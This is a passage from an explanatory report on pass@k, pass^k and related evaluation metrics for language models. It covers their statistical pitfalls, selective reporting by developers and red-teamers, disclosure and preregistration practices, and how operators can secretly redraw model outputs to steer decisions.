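Putting the observed success rate straight into the formula for repeated draws underestimates pass@5 on average. With the observed 30%, this shortcut gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83.2%, which would be exactly right if the true rate were known to be 30%. But a model with that true rate won't always succeed three times in ten. Averaged over all possible outcomes of ten draws, the shortcut gives 76.0% for such a model, while the unbiased estimate gives the correct 83.2%. Chen and colleagues warn against the shortcut for this reason.

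An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise, especially when $k$ is close to $n$. With ten draws per task, a task with no successes has an estimated pass@8 of 0%, and one lucky draw raises it to 80%. On a test of 30 questions, that draw adds 2.7 percentage points to the score. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) warns that rankings become unstable in this range.

The same problem affects pass^k. *AgentWorld* (2026) uses the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials, which gives a pass@8 of 100% and a pass^8 of 2.2%. It interprets the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 16.8%. With nine successes the estimate would have been 20%, and with ten it would have been 100%. These errors average out over many tasks, but the estimate for one task is nearly useless.

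The formulas also give a meaningless result if $n$ counts the wrong thing. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on coding agents with the same main title as Dragoi and colleagues' earlier paper, criticises evaluators who count one program's test cases as separate attempts. A program that passed three of its ten tests would then have a "pass@5" of 92%, although it was the only attempt and it failed.

### Two models with the same pass@1

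Suppose model A has a 50% chance of solving each task, while model B always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others. Both score 50% on pass@1, and Dragoi and colleagues use this pair to show how much that metric leaves out.

| k | A, pass@k | B, pass@k | A, pass^k | B, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 50% | 3.1% | 50% |
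| 10 | 99.9% | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |

Someone who wants A to win can report pass@10, and someone who prefers B can report pass^10. Changing k can also reverse the ranking under pass@k alone. If A's success rate is only 45% per draw, it loses to B on pass@1 but wins on pass@2, by 69.8% to 50%.

Under majority voting, A's score also depends on how its wrong answers are distributed. If they are scattered, the correct answer, at 45%, is the most common, and A will solve every task with enough draws. If A gives the same wrong answer in the other 55% of draws, it will solve none. B stays at 50% either way.

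A is better for a programmer who can test each draw and discard the failures. B is better for a company that can learn which tasks B handles and send the rest to people. Real models fall between the two. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' set-ups, the coding model Devstral-2 had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. GLM-5.3-Flash attempted 48 tasks from *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, three times each. It succeeded at least once on 54.2% of them and all three times on 31.2%.

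### A research dispute over large k

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared such models with their base models. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but narrows the range of problems it can solve at all.

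*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tested whether such reversals could be due to chance. Only one of nine public trained models showed both a reliable early lead and a reliable later loss. It did so narrowly, and no longer did after a correction for testing several models. The limit on answer length also mattered. At 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 30.6% of its draws, compared with 12.2% for the trained version, and the curves did not cross. At 16,000 tokens they crossed, but the evidence was too weak to rule out chance. At 32,000 the reversal was statistically supported.

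On 1,060 new competition problems with the longest limit, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model at some k between about 10 and 60, but two larger trained models did not. Yang traces the losses to the 2% to 3% of problems on which training had fixed the model on one wrong answer. Training can help on one problem and hurt on another that looked equally hard. The base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 draws, while one of the trained models solved the first in 105 of those draws and the second in none.

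So Yue and colleagues identified a real effect, but it is less general than they claimed. The dispute also shows that a comparison at large k can depend on settings that seem unrelated to k. A researcher who wanted the trained model to look better could have stopped at k = 8 or kept the 8,000-token limit, and either choice would have looked routine.

### Guessing

A model that guesses blindly on a question with four options is right 25% of the time, and at least one of ten guesses is right 94.4% of the time. It can therefore score about 94% on pass@10 without knowing any of the answers. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison for this reason.

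Open-ended questions can have the same problem if few answers are plausible. Dragoi and colleagues used a set of probability problems with only 30 different correct answers. Guessing one of the 30 at random each time would give a pass@100 of 96.6%. The base model they tested reached 100% after 8,192 draws.

To complement pass@k, they propose Cover@τ, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of draws. Writing this share as $G(\tau)$, they prove that

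$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau$$

Pass@k is therefore a weighted average of Cover@τ that gives more weight to rare successes as k grows. At k = 100, 99.4% of the weight falls on thresholds below 5%. Apart from sampling error, a blind guesser on four-option questions has a Cover@0.3 of zero no matter how many draws it makes.

In tests on five kinds of unfamiliar mathematics problem, the base model solved 14.9% of the problems in at least a fifth of draws but only 1.1% in at least four-fifths. After training with a common reinforcement-learning method, the figures rose to 22.7% and 12.0%. The training had mainly improved reliability, which would barely show up in pass@k at a large k. It does show up in Cover@τ, the share of problems solved in at least a fraction τ of draws, but someone still has to choose τ, so publishing the whole curve is safer.

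Some successes at large k come from valid reasoning rather than guessing. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind their base model's correct answers to the hardest school-mathematics questions it had solved. For 24 of the 25 questions, at least one draw reached the answer by valid reasoning.

*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32. That is sensible for problems with many possible answers, but it doesn't help with multiple choice, where blind guessing already gives a pass@32 of 99.99%.

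### Finding the correct draw

Pass@k measures how often a user would get a correct answer from k draws if they could always recognise one. Chen and colleagues measured how much this assumption matters on 164 programming problems. A version of Codex solved 37.7% of them with one draw. With 100 draws per problem, at least one passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers picked a draw without using the tests, by taking the one whose tokens the model had rated most probable on average, they solved 44.5%, keeping only about a sixth of the gain.

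Majority voting can also fall far short of pass@k. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that voting over draws from Llama-3-8B stalled near 43% on a set of mathematics problems, although pass@k reached 98%. More votes don't help on a problem where the model's most likely answer is wrong.

A program or a second model can check each draw, but most checkers make mistakes, and accepting a wrong answer ends the search too early, as a grader's false alarm does in a jailbreak test. If the checker accepts correct draws with probability $t$ and wrong ones with probability $f$, a user who takes the first accepted draw gets a correct one within $k$ draws with probability

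$$\frac{tp}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^k\right), \qquad s = tp + f(1-p)$$

The fraction in front, $tp/s$, is the share of accepted draws that are correct, and it is a ceiling that more draws cannot raise. The table assumes a checker that accepts every correct draw and 5% of wrong ones.

| Draws | Task solved in 10% of draws: pass@k | User gets a correct answer | Task solved in 1% of draws: pass@k | User gets a correct answer |
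|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 54.6% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 69.0% | 63.4% | 16.8% |

After 100 draws on the harder task, 83% of the time the user has a wrong answer that passed the check. A checker that never accepts a wrong answer puts no such ceiling on the success rate. A proof checker comes close, provided someone has stated the theorem correctly.

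Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, demonstrated the ceiling on short programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran a much larger set of tests to find the wrong ones. Weaker models had a higher share of wrong programs among those accepted. For some models, the share was so high that even unlimited draws would not have matched a single draw from GPT-4o.

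Extra draws can also do harm. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that accepting a wrong program does four times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the best limit was five draws or fewer for all four models they examined, even if the draws were free. The model solves easy tasks within the first few draws, so later draws go mostly to hard tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

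Today's models are much stronger, but the ceiling comes from the checker's errors and would disappear only if those did.

On three sets of programming tasks, Iyengar found that a stronger model's wrong programs were more likely to pass the tests than a weaker model's. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' findings, because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. For checkers that give a score, Iyengar attributes the effect to where the evaluator sets the passing threshold.

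Asking more judges doesn't reliably help either. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Suppose a judge accepts correct answers 90% of the time, a convincing third of the wrong answers 70% of the time, and the other wrong answers 5% of the time. If half of the sampled answers are correct, 77% of those accepted by a single judgment are correct. Taking the majority of very many judgments accepts every correct answer but also every convincing wrong one, so the share falls to 75%. Iyengar found that real judges met the condition for this drop on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

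A faulty grader can distort pass^k too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent returning only empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, higher than a GPT-4o agent. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and the grader counted doing nothing as success. Since the empty agent does the same thing every time, its pass^8 is also 38%.

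### Who gains from which metric

In February 2025, xAI announced Grok 3 in *Grok 3 Beta* (2025). Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) reports that the headline score of 93.3 on the 2025 AIME came from a majority vote over 64 draws. With one draw, Grok 3 scored 77.3. An OpenAI employee objected that people were comparing the 93.3 with o3-mini-high's 86.6. According to LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* (2025), the employee complained that xAI had left out o3-mini-high's majority-vote score, though OpenAI had earlier published similarly misleading charts of its own models.

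The vote doesn't use the answer key, so 93.3 is a fair score for a system that makes 64 draws, but comparing it with a rival's single-draw score is unfair. The choice of metric even reversed the order of xAI's own models. The smaller Grok 3 mini led Grok 3 by 82 to 77.3 with one draw and trailed it by 90.8 to 93.3 with 64.

The same choice arises wherever someone has a stake in the score:

| Setting | Who gains from a large k | Who gains from a small k | A quiet change of metric | Documented example |
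|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product claims | A seller whose customers get one draw | A seller who quotes pass^k as proof of reliability | Quoting pass@k as if users could pick the correct draw | Codex: 28.8% with one draw, 70.2% with 100, both openly labelled |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Anyone arguing for restrictions | A developer arguing that release is safe | Replacing "succeeded at least once" with an average | No clear public case |
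| Robustness tests | Researchers promoting an attack | The developer of the target model | Giving the average per attempt instead of the share of targets broken | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.1% at one attempt, 20.0% at 15 |
| Rival comparisons | The developer of the more varied model | The developer of the more consistent model | Many draws for one model and one for the other | Grok 3 and o3-mini-high |

For product claims, the right k is the number of draws a customer can make and check. Chen and colleagues note that a programmer using autocomplete has no tests ready and wants to see one suggestion, so the 70.2% doesn't describe that product. A seller can also tune the temperature separately for each metric. For one small Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, so a customer could not get both scores with the same settings. Sellers sometimes offer the extra draws as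 a separate product. Scientific American reported that the multi-agent version of xAI's later Grok 4 cost $300 a month, while the regular version cost $30.

In comparisons between rival systems, a result reported as "one attempt" can involve many samples. A system that writes ten patches and submits one has made a single submission, so its developer can call the result pass@1. The main SWE-bench Verified leaderboard includes both simple agents and systems that make several full attempts before submitting. The site has a separate comparison of the underlying models.

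In dangerous-capability tests, a developer has reasons to prefer different values of k for the same skill. Suppose a model finds a working software exploit in 2% of attempts. If all targets are equally hard, its pass@100 is 87%, which would impress buyers of security tools. A safety report could instead give the pass@1 of 2%. The larger figure is more relevant to the risk, because an attacker can run each exploit and see whether it works. For a dangerous laboratory procedure, where checking one attempt may take weeks and expensive materials, pass@100 would overstate what most attackers could do.

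In robustness tests, a success for the attacker is a failure for the model. The defender's pass^k is the share of targets that withstand all k attempts, which equals 1 minus the attacker's pass@k. A developer that reports 99% resistance per attempt has reported the defender's pass@1, which can be far higher than its pass^100.

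## How to report results when the reporter has a stake

Even a metric that everyone accepts gives a misleading number if the tester decides when to stop by looking at the results. Suppose a red-teamer repeats an attack until it works and then reports one success in $N$ tries. The report is true, but $1/N$ is on average much higher than the attack's actual success rate.

### Stopping at a success

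If each try succeeds with probability $p$, the first success comes on try $n$ with probability $p(1-p)^{n-1}$. The average reported rate is therefore

$$E\left[\frac{1}{N}\right] = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n}\,p(1-p)^{n-1} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

because $\sum x^n/n = -\ln(1-x)$. A true rate of 10% comes out as 25.6% on average, a rate of 1% as 4.7%, and a rate of 0.1% as 0.69%. Much of the excess comes from lucky starts. An attack with a 10% success rate works on the first try one time in ten, and the tester then reports 100%.

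The remedy is to continue until $r$ successes, with $r$ at least 2 and chosen in advance, and to report

$$\hat p = \frac{r-1}{N-1}$$

The tester stops at the $r$th success, so the last try always succeeds and its outcome carries no information. The other $r-1$ successes are equally likely to fall anywhere among the other $N-1$ tries, so for a given $N$, the fraction $(r-1)/(N-1)$ is the probability that the first try succeeded. Averaged over $N$, that probability is $p$. With $r = 1$, the same reasoning gives an estimate of 1 if the first try succeeded and 0 if it didn't, which is unbiased but ignores every later try.

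For a true rate of 10%:

| Successes before stopping | Average number of tries | Average of r/N | Average of (r−1)/(N−1) | Standard deviation of the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 25.6% | not usable | not usable |
| 2 | 20 | 16.5% | 10% | 12.5 points |
| 10 | 100 | 11.0% | 10% | 3.3 points |

Stopping at the second success removes the bias but leaves an estimate too noisy to be useful. Stopping at the tenth gives an estimate nearly as precise as one from a fixed 100 tries, which would have a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points. Most testers also set a maximum number of tries. If they reach it before the target number of successes, they should report successes divided by tries, which keeps the procedure as a whole unbiased.

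Stopping at the first success doesn't affect ASR@N, since a target that breaks on attempt 12 has broken within 200 attempts. But a tester who stops early can't report successes divided by attempts as the success rate per attempt.

No formula helps if the tester stops whenever the results look good. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of succeeding on each draw, and the tester stops as soon as successes outnumber failures. The tester will stop within 100 draws 92% of the time and can then report a success rate above 50%.

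A tester can also stop once the estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops sampling when the interval of plausible success rates is narrower than a preset width. A run of failures can narrow the interval too soon. In a simplified version with one success rate, a uniform prior and Pilditch's default settings, sampling would stop after 81 straight failures, which a model with a 1% success rate produces 44% of the time. The software therefore multiplies the interval's width by five when the estimated rate is below 1%. With that correction, the simplified version would stop after 416 straight failures, which the same model would produce only 1.5% of the time.

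### What the report has to contain

A fixed stopping rule prevents only one kind of selection. A tester with a stake in the result can still select in several other ways, and each needs its own disclosure.

| The report gives | What this blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The number of draws and the stopping rule, fixed beforehand | Stopping when the score looks good | Carrying out the whole plan several times and publishing one result |
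| Every run started, including crashed and discarded ones | Publishing the best run | Runs made before the list began or left off it |
| Successes and draws for each task | Choosing a flattering metric or dropping hard tasks | A lenient grader or a convenient benchmark |
| The curve over k | Choosing the k at which one model overtakes another | Choosing a temperature or length limit that favours one model |
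| The selector and its access to answers | Presenting pass@k as what a customer gets | Tuning the selector on the test questions |
| The cost per task, including discarded draws | Comparing 64 draws with one as if they were equal | Leaving out the cost of tuning |
| Intervals that account for tasks and draws | Presenting noise as progress | Selection among runs |

Crashed runs belong on the list because a tester can always find something wrong with a disappointing run. Suppose an evaluator throws out any run that scores below the model's average and tries again. The published score will be 0.8 standard deviations too high on average, or 1.2 points for a coding agent with a standard deviation of 1.5, and getting it takes only two runs on average. The plan should therefore specify what counts as a crash and what happens after one. Repeating every crashed run in full is fair if nobody can declare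 a crash after seeing the score. Publishing the partial results also helps, because a crashed run that was doing as well as the others was probably not abandoned for its score.

The number of successful draws on each task is the most useful item to report for the space it takes. For 500 tasks with ten draws each, these counts are a list of 500 numbers between 0 and 10. Anyone can use the list to calculate pass@k and pass^k for every k up to ten, so it hardly matters which of these the developer put in the headline. Readers still need the outputs to correct a bad grader's mistakes.

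The reporter has to state what information the selector had when it chose an output and which questions its developer used to tune it, since tuning on the test questions uses the answer key indirectly.

Intervals need more care, because there are two kinds. Let $x_i$ be the success rate on task $i$ over $n$ draws, with $K$ tasks and an overall average of $\bar x$. The variance of $\bar x$ is approximately

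$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_i \frac{x_i(1-x_i)}{n-1} \quad\text{for these tasks,}\qquad \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2 \quad\text{for tasks like them.}$$

An interval extends about two standard errors (square roots of the variance) on either side of the estimate. The left formula covers only the randomness of the draws, so enough draws can make its interval arbitrarily small. The right formula also covers the randomness in which tasks ended up in the benchmark, which more draws can't remove. A report from NIST, the US standards institute, makes the same distinction between accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy on the wider population of questions (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It estimates both, along with each question's difficulty, using a statistical model. In tests on 22 language models and three benchmarks, this method in many cases quantified uncertainty more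 precisely than current methods.

Neither kind of interval shows whether the reported run was selected from several. The best of ten runs has an interval about as narrow as that of a single run reported without selection, and the interval makes the number look more trustworthy than it is.

### Which number to put first

Even when the report includes all of this, someone still has to write the headline. The claim should determine the default headline, so that the developer doesn't choose it afterwards.

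To support a claim that a product works, the headline result should be pass@1, because a customer usually gets one draw. If the claim is that nobody needs to check the product's work, the headline should be pass^k, where k is the number of times the same job will recur between checks. A group of Princeton researchers made this point to NIST in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They ran agents five times per task and argue that evaluations should be required to include repeated runs. They write that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. Across the models they studied, released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly.

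Reports on safety or dangerous capabilities should lead with the share of targets or tasks on which an attacker succeeds at least once within a realistic number of attempts. That number depends on the price of an attempt, how many attempts the operator will tolerate, and how easily the attacker can recognise a success, so it is far larger for a chatbot prompt than for a laboratory procedure. The curve of success against attempts should continue past that number, since some attackers will be more patient than the developer assumed.

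Strong safety claims take a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of scenarios break within 1,000 attempts, a tester needs 59 randomly chosen scenarios that each withstand all 1,000, for a total of 59,000 failed attempts. This would cost about $5,300 at the nine cents per attempt that Hughes and colleagues paid to attack GPT-4o. A developer can reasonably extrapolate from fewer attempts, but should then label the figure a forecast in the headline.

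Developers usually want attacks to have a low success rate in safety tests, so publishing only the least successful of ten attack runs is also hidden selection. Readers can detect this from a full list of runs, but to judge how hard the attacker tried, they also need to know who designed the attacks, whether the attacker could learn from failures, and how much work went into adapting the attacks to this model.

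### What current guidance asks for

Published guidance covers many of these items, though often in a weaker form. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, has thirteen reporting items, including open data and code, statistical significance, guidance on interpretation, and comparison with simple baselines, such as an agent that does nothing. None of the ten benchmarks they assessed satisfied every reporting item, and eight came with no acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design. But the checklist is mainly about whether a benchmark is sound, and none of its reporting items covers how many runs a developer started before publishing one.

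NIST's main document on the subject is AI 800-2, which is voluntary. NIST announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, released it as a draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. According to the Princeton comment, the draft suggests reporting results for individual items as well as averages, describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, and correctly names both sources of variation, the model's draws and the choice of test items. The researchers object that it treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In November, NIST opened another draft for comment until 22 February, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability people gain from using an AI system.

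*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has the most detailed advice on discarded runs. The network is made up of government institutes and has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The document advises evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded, to keep full logs, and to label every log as a debugging, development or final run. It also describes preregistration as best practice. An evaluator who followed all of this would have nearly everything needed for an honest list of runs, but the document doesn't clearly require evaluators to publish these records. It also doesn't cover red-team testing, where the number of attempts matters most.

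As a rule of thumb, the Network recommends tuning on 70% to 80% of a benchmark's questions and reporting results only on the rest. This prevents the selector problem described above but makes the results less precise. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the final interval becomes roughly twice as wide, and a 30-question mathematics test would be left with six to nine questions.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations in model cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. At minimum, a card must state what results would have changed the developer's conclusion about the model's danger. For full credit, it must also say whether the developer registered that interpretation of the results in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. This guards against a developer setting the danger threshold after seeing the score, but not against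 one keeping the threshold and running the test again.

### Registering plans and runs

Preregistration means filing a study plan before collecting the data. Medical researchers have done this for decades, and ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, now holds more than half a million entries. Psychologists took it up after a large project repeated published studies and got statistically significant results in only 36% of them, compared with 97% of the originals. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, notes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Some of that difference may be due to which researchers choose to preregister, but it is what one would expect if preregistration stops researchers from selecting favorable results.

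*Reproducibility* (2025) observed that AI research venues did not require preregistration. Vaccaro argues for requiring it in experiments that treat models as subjects, where another trial takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro tested whether models' answers drift towards a number mentioned earlier, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have published almost any conclusion by choosing which combination to report. In Vaccaro's template, researchers state the retry limit, how they treat refusals, and the history of pilot tests. The pilot history matters because someone who tried fifteen prompts before registering one may already have chosen the prompt that gives the desired result.

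Registering a plan doesn't prove that nobody ran the test first. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses this by using models released after registration. Its researchers tested 14 existing models, registered their protocol on 25 March 2026, and committed to applying it to certain kinds of future model. Six eligible models followed, and the first, Grok 4.20, provided the confirmatory test. Outsiders can't have already run the test on an unreleased model, but the method works badly for developers, who have their own models long before release.

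A register of runs goes further than a register of plans, because it also records what happened. The evaluator enters each run before it starts, and the entry stays there whether the run finishes or not. Entries have to be public eventually, or a developer could register ten plans and mention only one. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), for example, describes a study that logged 147 amendments to its plan, kept every negative result, and stopped four defective launches. The paper also proposes three grades of evidence: preregistered and audited results, unaudited results from several seeds, and results from a single seed. Logging so many amendments is honest, but few readers will check whether any of them favoured the result, so it helps to state in each one whether its author had already seen scores.

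### Cost, secrecy and false reports

Most of the disclosures cost almost nothing, because the runs have already happened and the software has logged them. Extra runs are another matter. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend a power calculation to decide how many are worth making. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ between two agents, each agent needs about

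$$m = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs. With a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. At the average of 213 million tokens per run in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, nine runs of each agent would use 3.8 billion tokens. A developer that can't afford this can publish one run, provided it doesn't claim a two-point improvement.

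An evaluator can run far fewer trials by stopping once the score is precise enough. Pilditch tested the software on nine evaluations, each with about 200 questions and ten repetitions. It would have cut the number of trials by between 57% and 97%, and the scores moved by 0.6 percentage points on average. The largest change was 2.2 points, which is fine for a rough score but serious when two rivals are two points apart. An evaluator comparing close rivals therefore has to set a narrower precision target and run more trials.

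Some transcripts should stay confidential because they explain how to make a weapon, and some test questions because developers could train on them. But reporters can still publish the number of successes on each question, identifying the question only by a code number. Developers may be more reluctant to reveal how many unreleased versions they tested. They could give a list of those versions to a third party, or publish a commitment, which is a short string computed from the list. The string reveals nothing about the list's contents but lets others check later whether the list has changed.

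The hardest objection is that a dishonest developer can leave discarded runs off the list if nobody outside can see them, so the rules will burden only honest developers. This is partly true, but a false list is riskier than silence because one employee or leaked log can expose it. Detailed reports are also easier to test. Suppose a developer inflates a coding score by 2.3 points, and outsiders repeat the test ten times. If the developer published a single run, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 14% of the time, so the outsiders have shown little. If it claimed the score was an average of ten runs, chance would produce the gap less than once in a thousand times. This comparison works only if the outsiders can use the same model with the same settings.

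Third parties can also run the tests themselves. In July 2026, NIST began a testing programme that uses data developers can't access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A developer can't privately repeat a test it doesn't have, so whoever holds the questions can keep a complete register of runs. The developer could still submit several versions of a model, and the register should show those too.

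Outsiders need access to the logs to check tests that developers run in-house. In September 2026, frontier AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Evaluators with this access could compare a model card with the company's record of runs, which may be the most practical check on hidden selection. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

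Outside evaluators can have a stake as well. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the Forum's independence standard can't deal with evaluators' hopes of future access. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to prefer whichever of two runs makes the developer look better, and should therefore publish the same list of runs that a developer should. Letting companies respond before publication also carries a risk. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. That is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit. But if the evaluator tests again after the fix, the report should give both results, because omitting the first would amount to discarding a run.

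### A sample report

The following invented report covers one coding agent and two claims. Its arithmetic is consistent, so a reader can recalculate the curves and intervals from the per-task record.

| Item | Reliability on coding tasks | Resistance to prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | The agent solves 51.5% of tasks on one attempt (pass@1) and 33.4% on all of five attempts (pass^5) | An attacker succeeds in 15.0% of scenarios within 200 attempts |
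| Plan, registered before the first full run | 200 tasks, 10 draws each, no early stopping; any run that a server failure interrupts is repeated in full | 60 scenarios, up to 200 attempts each; a scenario ends at its first confirmed success |
| Reason for the number of attempts | Customers repeat similar jobs about five times between reviews | Twice the number that account monitoring normally allows |
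| Runs started | 12: ten complete, one that a server failure ended after 83 tasks (44 solved), and one pilot on 5 tasks outside the test | 2: one complete, and one pilot on 3 scenarios outside the test |
| Record per task | 60 tasks solved in 0 of 10 draws, 20 tasks in 2, 30 tasks in 5, 30 tasks in 8, and 60 tasks in all 10 | 51 scenarios never broke; the others first broke on attempts 1, 3, 6, 9, 22, 37, 48, 81 and 163 |
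| Curve | At k = 1, 2, 5 and 10, pass@k is 51.5%, 60.1%, 67.7% and 70.0%; pass^k is 51.5%, 42.9%, 33.4% and 30.0% | 1.7% after 1 attempt, 6.7% after 10, 11.7% after 50, 13.3% after 100, 15.0% after 200 |
| Selector and grader | No selector; hidden tests grade each draw, and the agent cannot read them | An automatic grader flags successes and two people check each one; the attack resumes after a false alarm |
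| Attacker | None | A model that sees its earlier failures; its developers tuned it on other scenarios against this agent |
| Cost | $1.90 per draw; $3,800 for the complete runs and $167 for the other two | $0.06 per attempt; $634 for 10,570 attempts, plus $15 for the pilot |
| 95% interval | pass@1: 50.2% to 52.8% for these tasks, 45.7% to 57.3% for similar tasks; pass^5: 27.2% to 39.5% for similar tasks | 8.1% to 26.1% for similar scenarios, at 200 attempts |
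| Result that would have changed the decision | A pass^5 below 30% would have ruled out unsupervised use | More than 20% of scenarios broken would have delayed release |
| Outside check | An independent evaluator compared this list with the server logs | The same evaluator held the scenarios and ran the test |

A less scrupulous developer could have used the same runs to announce that the agent solves 70% of tasks and resists 98.3% of attacks, by reporting pass@10 for the first figure and a single attempt per scenario for the second. The full report also gives readers grounds to disagree with the developer, because both intervals cross the thresholds in the second-to-last row. The agent might well fail either test on a new set of tasks or scenarios.

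## Operators who redraw before delivering an answer

Others can test the claim behind a published score, but someone who asks a deployed model for advice usually gets one answer and no report of how it was chosen. Before delivering that answer, the operator can draw $n$ answers, score each in private, pick one and delete the rest. Picking the highest-scoring answer is called best-of-n.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes best-of-n as a simple and popular way to improve a model's answers. In one legitimate use, an operator may score several draws with a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer, and deliver the one that scores highest. An operator can similarly filter for safety by redrawing whenever a classifier flags an answer as harmful.

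An operator can use the same software to steer decisions by changing the score. An insurer, for example, could give higher scores to draws that reject a claim. The difference lies in whose interests the score serves and whether the user knows about it. If a bank announces that it makes five assessments and uses the strictest, the policy is harsh, but applicants can object. If the bank instead hides the four milder assessments and tells an applicant that the model rejected the application, it is attributing its own decision to the model.

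### From 20% to 67% in five draws

Suppose a model recommends rejecting a borderline insurance claim in 20% of draws and paying it in the other 80%. The insurer draws up to five times, stops at the first rejection, and delivers the last draw. All five draws recommend payment with probability $0.8^5$, or 32.8%, so the claimant receives a rejection 67.2% of the time.

The insurer makes 3.36 draws on average, and 67.2% is also 3.36 times 20%. This is no coincidence. If a verdict has probability $p$ per draw and the operator stops when it appears, then

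$$1-(1-p)^n = p \times \frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}$$

and the fraction on the right is the average number of draws. The verdict becomes more likely by exactly that factor.

| How often the model gives the verdict | How often the operator delivers it, with up to five draws | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 4.9 times |
| 5% | 22.6% | 4.5 times |
| 20% | 67.2% | 3.4 times |
| 50% | 96.9% | 1.9 times |

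Redrawing multiplies the probability of a rare verdict by the largest factor, but it adds far more percentage points in borderline cases. It therefore mostly changes decisions that would be easy to defend either way.

Suppressing a verdict is easier than promoting one. If the insurer wanted to avoid rejecting this claim, it would deliver a rejection only if all five draws were rejections, a 1 in 3,125 chance. The operator of a shopping assistant could use redraws in the same way to almost never mention a competitor that the model recommends in a fifth of its draws.

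### How far selection can shift the odds

Choosing among $n$ draws can make an output at most $n$ times as likely as it is in a single draw. The operator can deliver an output $y$ only if at least one draw is $y$. Each draw is $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, so the chance of this is at most $n\,\pi(y)$. The same argument applies to any group of outputs, such as all answers that reject the claim, and to any way of choosing among the draws. It assumes that every draw comes from the same model with the same input and settings. An operator who secretly adds an instruction to the prompt can exceed this limit.

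For best-of-n, Beirami and colleagues give the exact probabilities. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best draw is $y$ if all $n$ draws score no higher than $y$ but not all of them score lower:

$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

The lowest-scoring output therefore falls from probability $\pi(y)$ to $\pi(y)^n$, while a rare output with the highest score becomes almost $n$ times as likely.

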